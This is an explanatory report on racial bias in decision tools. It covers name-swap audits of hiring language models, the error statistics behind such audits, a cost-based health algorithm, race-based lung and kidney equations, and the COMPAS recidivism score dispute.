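# Racial Bias in AI Systems: Which Groups It Favours and How That Changes with Context

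## Which way a racial bias runs, and how it is tested

An AI system is racially biased if it scores people, advises on them or makes decisions about them differently depending on their race. Some hospitals use formulas to pick out patients for extra care. Some US courts consult scores that estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest. Employers, doctors and ordinary users ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about particular people. Researchers have tested all of these kinds of system and found that some systems treat Black people worse than White people in the same position and others treat them better, while some well-designed tests have found no difference. The favoured group can also change within one system when the task or the wording changes.

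### The racial gap and its direction

The racial gap is the rate at which Black people receive the favourable outcome minus the rate at which White people do, with everything else equal where the test allows it. Some studies compare other pairs of groups, and the same definition applies to them. The direction of a gap is the group it favours, which is White people if the gap is negative and Black people if it is positive. When the direction is stated in words, the size can be given without a minus sign.

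In a hypothetical test, a tester writes 1,000 job applications and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name. One copy has a name common among Black Americans and the other has a name common among White Americans. A screening program then assesses each copy separately and recommends for or against an interview.

| Recommended for interview | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both copies | 200 |
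| Neither copy | 740 |
| Only the copy with the White name | 45 |
| Only the copy with the Black name | 15 |

The White-named copies succeed 245 times in 1,000 (24.5%) and the Black-named copies 215 times (21.5%). Subtracting the White rate from the Black rate gives 21.5 − 24.5 = −3, a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of White applicants. The 940 pairs with matching answers add equally to both rates, so the gap can be calculated from the other 60 alone. Only the Black-named copy succeeds in 15 of these and only the White-named copy in 45, which gives (15 − 45) / 1,000 = −3%. For the same reason, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use only the pairs that split to test for bias in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of fourteen language models.

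Papers differ in which group's rate they subtract from the other's. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a positive number means a bias in favour of White applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, a positive number means a bias in favour of minority applicants. Because the same sign has opposite meanings in the two papers, it is safer to state the direction in words, as in "favours White applicants by 3 points".

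The calculation also requires deciding which outcome is good for the person. A job applicant benefits from a callback for interview, while a defendant benefits from a shorter prison sentence or none. A program that recommends prison for 40% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants in otherwise identical cases therefore favours White defendants by 5 percentage points, although the figure for Black defendants is higher.

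In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no decisions about people and required that "yes" benefit the person concerned. They discarded badly constructed drafts and those where "yes" was not clearly a benefit, such as whether to issue a weather warning, and kept 70.

Medical decisions are harder to score this way because more care is not always better. An extra scan may catch a tumour, or it may only add cost and radiation. A stronger painkiller may relieve pain or lead to dependence. One of the 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues kept is whether to order a medical test, and a yes is good only for a patient who needs the test. Without a standard for the right amount of care, a finding that a system gives one group more care shows how large the difference is, but not clearly which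 group it favours.

### How much of a gap is chance

Another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure, even from the same program. The standard error measures how far such figures typically stray from the truth through the luck of which cases the tester happened to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for two models that answer the same questions, and it serves equally well for one model that answers two versions of each question. Take the difference within each pair, find the variance of those differences, divide by the number of pairs, and take the square root:

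standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of pairs)

In the invented example, the standard error is 0.77 points. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here from 1.5 to 4.5 points in favour of White applicants. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true gap. When the interval excludes zero, researchers call the gap statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that an unbiased system would rarely produce a gap this large by chance.

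Matched copies make the test more precise because they remove the variation that comes from some applications being stronger than others. If the tester had instead sent 1,000 Black-named applications and 1,000 unrelated White-named ones, and found the same two success rates, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The interval would run from 0.7 points in favour of Black applicants to 6.7 points in favour of White applicants. Because that range includes zero, the test could not establish which group the bias favoured.

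If the 60 split pairs had divided 32 to 28, the gap would have been 0.4 points in favour of White applicants, with an interval running from 1.1 points in favour of Black applicants to 1.9 in favour of White applicants. This would be a null result, meaning that the test detected no difference. It would make gaps of more than about two points unlikely, but it would not establish equal treatment. A gap of one point against Black applicants would still be possible, and over a million applications from Black candidates that would mean 10,000 lost interviews.

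Two common mistakes make chance look like bias. One is to treat related questions as independent. Ten rewordings of one application carry much less information than ten different applications, and on one reading test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40 to 60% too small. The other mistake is to run many tests and report only the significant results. Twenty tests of an unbiased system will, on average, produce one "significant" gap at the 5% level.

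### Different treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, describe disparate treatment as treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention race falls more heavily on one group without a sound justification. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job.

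Different treatment and unequal results require different tests. A paired audit gives a decision-maker two cases that are identical except for the signal of race and compares the answers, so it detects different treatment. Detecting unequal results requires comparing outcomes across a real population, where people differ in many ways besides race.

Gaebler and colleagues tested for bias in two ways, by comparing pass rates and by altering applications, using the same 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate the real applications from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. These estimates were imprecise, but the larger problem was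 that the groups might have differed in their qualifications, which a comparison of pass rates alone cannot rule out. So the researchers made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender while keeping the qualifications the same. Across eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the versions with Black, Hispanic and Asian names generally scored moderately higher than those with White names.

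Paired audits that swap only names can also miss the effect of other clues to race. A program that deletes every name before scoring will pass such a test perfectly. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the differences in pass rates hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and gender from what remained.

Audits also miss bias from earlier in a person's life. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reports that the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas distinguish direct discrimination, by the current decision-maker, from systemic discrimination, which carries over from earlier stages or other areas of life. If past employers unfairly passed over a Black applicant, her résumé is thinner than it should be. An audit that puts a White name on the same résumé will not detect that earlier discrimination.

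### From housing tests to résumés

The paired audit is older than AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to US civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document discrimination that was still legal. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests in which Black and White testers, matched as closely as possible, looked for homes. These tests were expensive, and critics doubted that any two people could be alike in everything but race. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, which might have unintentionally influenced their behavior.

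Paper applications avoid these objections. British researchers had used them since about 1970, and the best-known American study is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four résumés to each, two with distinctively White names and two with distinctively Black ones. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and used a street survey to check that people associated them with the intended race. The four résumés differed because an employer would have noticed duplicates, but the researchers assigned the names at random, which over many résumés makes the comparison as fair as if the résumés had been identical.

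Applicants with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because callbacks were rare, this meant 50% more callbacks for White names. Black applicants were a third less likely to get a callback, which Vecchione and colleagues mistakenly describe as 50% less likely. Employers treated the two groups equally for about 88% of the advertisements, nearly always because they called nobody. The whole gap came from the remaining advertisements, where 111 employers favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the Black applicants.

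Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Each vacancy received up to four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one White name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This 2.1-point gap favours White applicants and has a standard error of 0.17 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.4 points. Researchers usually compare the gaps they find in hiring models with the human gaps from these two studies.

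An average gap can hide large differences between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An average gap of zero can also hide real biases that run in opposite directions. Men and women had almost exactly equal contact rates overall, yet Kline and colleagues found strong evidence that some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

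Researchers disagree about what a name test measures. Salinas and colleagues hold that it measures the effect of a name, which is not quite the effect of race, and so is relevant to disparate impact. Kline and colleagues regard an employer's response to an applicant's perceived race as disparate treatment. The evidence on human employers tends to support Kline and colleagues, who detected no difference in contact rates among distinctively Black first names, as one would expect if the names mainly conveyed race. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. This may not hold for a language model, which could have learned other associations with particular names.

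### Testing language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers make one. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. They may train it further on chosen examples, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the rest. Both stages can affect the direction of a bias. Text written by people carries their stereotypes, and post-training may suppress these, leave them in place or overcorrect, creating a bias in the opposite direction. Gaebler and colleagues consider post-training essential for preventing openly discriminatory output, but warn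 that it can leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

In some respects a model is easier to audit than an employer. If each application is submitted in a separate session with no memory of the others, the tester can send applications that are identical except for the name. The test doesn't waste recruiters' time, and it can cover decisions that nobody could ethically fake with real people, such as parole or an organ transplant. Tamkin and colleagues used 70 decisions, including these two. They could also see the probability that the model assigned to "yes", which reveals differences too small to change the answer.

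A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's results can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Salinas and colleagues dealt with this by running each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 answers. Gao and colleagues instead turned the randomness off, which Miller advises against because it changes the behaviour being tested.

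These early audits found bias in different directions. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for figures such as an opening offer for a used car or a starting salary, and its advice tended to disadvantage people with Black names. Tamkin and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for yes-or-no decisions and found that it favoured Black people when the prompt stated race outright. When only names signalled race, the difference for Black people was not statistically significant. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, the tasks and the cues used to signal race all differed. The cue can matter by itself. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, over 14.8 million prompts, in which the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

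Tests of a model's recommendations also cover only one step in a longer process, since a recruiter or judge may follow the advice, ignore it or correct for it. Most audits of human hiring have the same limitation because they stop at the callback, and Vecchione and colleagues point to evidence of substantial further discrimination between callback and job offer. Swapping names also can't test a formula that takes in only past medical bills or past arrests, so researchers have to look at how its scores turn out for real Black and White populations.

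## Health algorithms: the outcome predicted and the use made of it

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients and pick out those likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The tool ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients, even though it did not take race as an input. The researchers could trace the cause because they had the input data, the quantity the tool predicted and the patients' later medical records, while outside researchers rarely see more than a tool's scores.

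### Cost as a stand-in for need

The software uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Health systems treat a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The hospital in the study automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients with scores above the 55th percentile.

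Obermeyer and colleagues compared data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. Medical tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

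Among equally sick people, the software favoured White patients, although it placed a larger share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, which works out at roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. If health were ignored, this gap of about 1.7 points would suggest a bias in favour of Black patients, but they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients.

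To estimate how many Black patients were missing from the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working tool could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used illness counts from the same year that the software has to predict.

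### Accurate for cost, biased for health

A score is calibrated across races if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their race. (Calibration can conflict with other measures of fairness, a problem best known from sentencing.) This score was close to calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for illness:

average cost at a given score: Black patients ≈ White patients

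average illness at a given score: Black patients > White patients

Among patients with mid-range scores, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A company that checked only its cost predictions would have found only a small error, an underestimate of what Black patients cost.

An algorithm can predict cost accurately and still rank Black patients below equally sick White patients, because the health system spends less on the Black patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two patients have four illnesses each, and next year the White patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,200. A perfect forecast of cost ranks the Black patient lower. To get the same score as the White patient, a Black patient must be sick enough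 to cost $10,000 too, which usually means having more than four illnesses. Better forecasting would not fix this, because the forecast is already right about cost.

The spending also went to different kinds of care, as Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations. Poorer patients may lack transport or time off work even when they have insurance, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the medical system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

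Whether the score was biased depends partly on the purpose of the programme. For a health system that wanted only to find its most expensive patients, the score worked about equally well for both races. The researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used tools judged all of them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and they increase spending on services such as primary care. Total cost is therefore a poor guide to who will benefit, even for an insurer concerned only with money.

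### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, again without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They tested each model on patients whose records they had left out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
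|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the Black share, while the models' predictive accuracy differed much less. A health system that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness would lose a modest amount of accuracy about spending and gain a similar amount about illness. An illness count may still understate need among people with poor access to care, because patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

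Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

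The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with equal scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health, still without including race. This cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

Some health systems still use cost as a target. In December 2024, UCLA Health began using an AI model to predict costs for patients on one type of Medicare plan, and it enrols the 250 with the highest predicted cost in its care management programme. It is testing this approach in a randomised trial. The programme's stated goal is to reduce patients' use of care, and a cost target suits that goal better than it would suit treating the sickest patients. But such a model will still tend to give low rankings to people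 who use less care than they need. Whether this produces a racial gap at UCLA depends on how spending there differs between equally sick patients of different races, which would have to be measured.

### Lung tests and the use of a result

A formula that does include race can favour different groups according to what people do with its output. Lung tests are the clearest case. The patient blows into a device called a spirometer, which records the total volume of air breathed out and the volume in the first second. The doctor then compares these with the values expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height:

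percent of predicted = measured volume / expected volume × 100

For decades the expected volume usually depended on race as well. The standard 2012 equations set it lower for Black and Asian people than for White and Hispanic people. In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published a race-neutral replacement called GLI-Global. It uses the same data and amounts to a weighted average across the racial groups.

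Diao and colleagues compared the two sets of equations in a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One of their examples is a 72-year-old Black woman who was waiting for a lung transplant in 2020 and could breathe out 1.96 litres. This was 75% of the expected volume under the race-based equation and 65% under the race-neutral one. The lower figure would have made her case look more urgent, moved her up 150 places on a list of 1,399 and shortened her expected wait by 4.6 weeks.

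The same drop could both help and harm a younger worker. Many US states set injury compensation using the American Medical Association's guide to rating permanent impairment. Under the guide, a fall from 75% to 65% raises a worker's impairment by one class, which can raise the payment. But the fire service's medical standard generally excludes anyone below 70%, so the same worker could no longer be a firefighter. The race-based equation had made Black patients' lungs look healthier, which prevented some of them from getting compensation and allowed others to keep working.

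Employers have long understood the financial side of race-based medical criteria. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1990s lawsuit in Baltimore over lung damage from asbestos. The manufacturer, Owens Corning, relied on the medical profession's guidelines to argue that Black workers could not join the class action because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. In 1999, the judge rejected race-based limits, overruling his earlier guidance.

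### Estimated gains and losses

Diao and colleagues drew on records from 369,077 people in five data sets, and used a national health survey to project the effects of switching completely to GLI-Global across the United States. The transplant figures come from the actual 2020 waiting list. They group Black candidates with Asian candidates, and White candidates with Hispanic candidates.

| Use of the test | Black people | White people | Group the switch favours |
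|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of moderate or severe impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer | Black people |
| Veterans' disability payments, per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less | Black people |
| Place on the lung transplant list | 21 places higher on average | 4 places lower on average | Black people |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 lose it | 1.27 million gain it | White people |
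| Diagnosis of moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer | Depends on which diagnoses are right |

The average transplant waiting time changed little, falling by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and rising by 1.1 days for White and Hispanic ones. This effect no longer applies, because the US allocation system has not used spirometry to set priority since an update in 2021. The firefighting figures cover working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work. Most of them will never apply to a fire department, since the country has only about a million active firefighters.

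The money for veterans would be more concentrated. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain, most by $1,991 or $4,110 a year and a few by $27,600, while 150,000 White veterans would lose up to $4,110. These totals are uncertain, with a 95% interval of $0.58 billion to $1.61 billion for Black veterans' total gain. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

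Lung cancer surgery removes part of the lung, so surgeons hesitate to operate when a patient's breathing is already weak. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend the operation for Black patients when they saw race-neutral lung-function results. This harms patients who could have survived the operation and been cured, but protects those whose lungs were weaker than the old equation suggested. Whether the change helps or harms Black patients overall depends on how many fall into each group, which can't be determined from the surgeons' recommendations alone.

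### Kidney equations

Estimates of kidney function had a similar adjustment. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and use it with age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. A widely used equation from 2009 then multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to get sicker before the waiting time began. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

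The same adjustment could keep a patient on a drug. Doctors should not prescribe metformin, a common diabetes medicine, when the estimate is below 30. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 27 to 31, so the patient could keep taking it. This helped if the higher figure was correct, but otherwise put the patient at risk.

A new equation for estimating kidney function dropped race in 2021. Doctors can compare kidney equations with a direct measurement of filtration to see which is more accurate. No such gold standard exists for lungs, as Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality*, and this is one reason the argument about lung equations has lasted longer.

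### Arguments for and against removing race

The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung medicine, recommended race-neutral equations for interpreting lung function tests in 2023. According to UCSF Health's *New ATS recommendation use race neutral equations for pulmonary function test interpretation*, the society was concerned that race-based equations could teach doctors that race marks innate biological differences. It also argued that doctors who treat lower lung function as normal for Black patients may overlook causes they could address.

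The "healthy" people from whom researchers derived the expected values may not all have had healthy lungs. If more of the Black volunteers had breathed polluted air or had mild undiagnosed disease, their lower average would reflect that damage, and an equation built on it would make the damage look normal. Diao and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim to have proved it. Khazanchi and colleagues trace the same problem to an influential 1974 study of asbestos workers, which found lower average lung volumes in healthy Black men and played down social and economic explanations. Yet the same study found no racial difference in the breathing capacity that a man needed for a given level of exercise, which is evidence against a racial adjustment when judging whether someone can do a physical job.

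Opponents of race-neutral equations worry mainly that healthy people would be falsely diagnosed. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 66 lung specialists, nearly all at academic hospitals. A quarter named misclassification of disease as the main drawback of race-neutral equations, and 13% named a loss of precision. One respondent thought that social and economic conditions did not seem to explain the whole difference between groups. Another pointed out that the race-neutral equation is still derived using race, since it averages over racial groups.

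Tests of accuracy have not settled which equation to use. Diao and colleagues measured how often each equation gave a lower result to a person who later fell ill or died than to a person who did not. A useless test would score 50% and a perfect one 100%. For death from any cause within ten years, both equations scored 62%, and across all the outcomes they never differed by more than about one percentage point. Equations with such similar scores can still give millions of people different diagnoses, because the score depends on how an equation ranks people, while a diagnosis depends on which side of a fixed cut-off they fall. At the standard cut-off, the race-neutral equation found more of the Black patients who were ill but also flagged more who were not. Among White and Hispanic patients, it found fewer who were ill and flagged fewer who were not.

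A study at Massachusetts General Hospital offers some evidence that many of the new diagnoses are correct. Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025) reports that the study followed 24,662 patients, and that the race-neutral equation moved 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal. The reclassified patients' lung function then declined at a similar rate to that of patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. Vyas and Levy take this as a sign that the old equation had missed real disease. Vyas also led the study, and it covers only one hospital, but later decline is a better test of the new diagnoses than agreement with either equation.

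White and Hispanic patients who lose a diagnosis or a payment also have grounds for complaint. Vyas and Levy reply that the change corrects an error and should not count as redistribution. Khazanchi and colleagues also deny that the old ratings were more accurate, but they take the losses more seriously and suggest accepting both equations for a limited time. They think it is a larger mistake to let one breathing test decide whether someone is fit to work. Little evidence links the AMA's cut-offs to what people can do, and a small difference in the result can move someone into another class. The choice of equation would matter less if assessments also included tests of the tasks in a person's job and records of symptoms and oxygen use.

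The case for dropping race from health algorithms is strong for kidney function, where estimates can be checked directly, and for decisions that give treatment to people who have waited too long for it. The case is weaker for decisions about jobs and surgery, where dropping race can make some Black patients lose access to them and there is little evidence on who benefits.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

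Vyas and Levy count at least eight clinical formulas that developers have revised since 2020 to remove race, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Kidney equations changed fastest. The share of laboratories using the race-free version rose from 30% in 2022 to 66% in 2023, according to figures that Brems and colleagues cite. The national transplant network also ordered transplant centres to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost under the old equation.

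The change is still incomplete. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. In October McGovern (2026) reported in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems had adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly.

Adoption of race-neutral lung equations is further behind. In the early 2024 survey by Brems and colleagues, 54% of the specialists who answered the question said their laboratory used one. The true national figure was probably lower, because academic hospitals tend to adopt new guidelines first and only 29% of those invited took part. Almost two-thirds of respondents favoured race-neutral equations, but only about half could correctly say how a Black and a White patient's results would compare under each type of equation.

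The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted the race-free kidney equation promptly in 2021, but paused its switch to GLI-Global after about 30% of its laboratories had changed over. It wanted more evidence on disability payments and cancer surgery, the issues raised by Diao and by Bonner. In May 2026, Vyas and Levy still listed this among the reasons for slow progress, and wrote that some health systems had rejected the new equations outright.

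Since May 2025 a federal rule under the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals and doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use. Khazanchi and colleagues warned that those who kept race-based lung equations might be breaking this rule, though they could not say whether the government would enforce it. But in July 2025 other federal rules, including some on workplace safety and veterans' benefits, still required race-based equations in some programmes. The AMA's editorial panel had agreed a year earlier to recommend GLI-Global in its impairment guide, but the new text had not yet appeared.

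In hospitals that do switch, the change can affect many patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed tests from 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89% of them Black. Under the new equations, the proportion of Black patients with an abnormal one-second volume rose from 37.4% to more than half.

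Race adjustments also affect how regulators judge clinics. Medicare, the public insurance system for older and disabled Americans, rates dialysis centres partly on how many of their patients die, after adjusting for how sick those patients were. In July 2025 it stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data used in this adjustment. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), dropping this data could make thousands of centres look better or worse even if their care stays the same, and patients may use those ratings to choose where to get treatment.

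## Recidivism scores in sentencing: base rates, errors and judges

A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to break the law again. US courts use these scores when they set bail, choose sentences and decide on parole, and a low score can lead to probation instead of jail. Black defendants tend to receive higher scores than White defendants. Whether this difference is bias depends partly on which errors one counts. How much the difference affects sentences depends on judges, who are free to ignore the scores.

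### What goes into a score

Most of these tools are checklists. Each fact about the defendant carries points, and the total places the defendant in a band such as low, moderate or high risk. The usual inputs are age, gender and criminal record. Many tools add employment or housing, and some add mental health, drug use or family ties. Developers set the points by searching court and police records for facts that correlated with later arrests or convictions. In the online appendix to their research on Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list 27 states that use such tools at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits them.

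Most recidivism scoring tools are AI only in a loose sense. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one tool in use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Race is not an input, but many of the inputs differ by race. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the checklist Virginia used for drug, theft and fraud cases. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. Among defendants with the same recommended prison term under the state's guidelines, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk rating. Previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial difference in scores.

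None of these tools predicts very well. In a review of six pretrial tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a person who reoffended scored higher than one who did not 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for Virginia's checklist was 58%, partly because it covered only people with similar, nonviolent offences. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model from fuller records, including race, and it reached 59%.

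### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates people from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, counting a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

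| COMPAS rating and what followed | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk (the false negative rate). Both differences favoured White defendants, by 21 and 20 percentage points.

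Northpointe's researchers replied that a given score meant a similar chance of rearrest for both groups, and the same table supports them. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were rearrested. By this test the difference was small and, if anything, favoured Black defendants, because those rated higher-risk were slightly more likely to be rearrested than White defendants with the same rating.

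In 2019, Barenstein identified a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters applied the two-year limit only to people without new arrests, so the table includes too many people who were rearrested. This inflates the rearrest rates of both groups but does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest.

### How both sets of figures can be true

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, that four quantities determine one another:

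FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. If PPV is 0.6, for example, 40 of every 100 flags are wrong and 60 are correct, a ratio of two-thirds. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

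Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates but the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.4). A flag is then equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people with new arrests.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
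| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, and its wrong flags rise in proportion. It also has fewer people with no new arrest, so the wrong flags are spread over fewer people. Both effects raise the false positive rate.

The pattern was similar in Broward County, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in ProPublica's table had a new arrest. If both groups had had the average positive predictive value and false negative rate for all these defendants, the false positive rates would still have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. That gap is roughly three-quarters of the one ProPublica found.

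The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never wrongly flags anyone. Otherwise, equalising false positive rates means giving up something else. To bring the first group's rate down to 17% with PPV still at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 74% of the people in that group with new arrests, compared with 40% in the other. Alternatively, courts could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants by setting a higher cut-off for them. But courts would then treat defendants with the same score differently depending on their race, which US law would probably count as disparate treatment.

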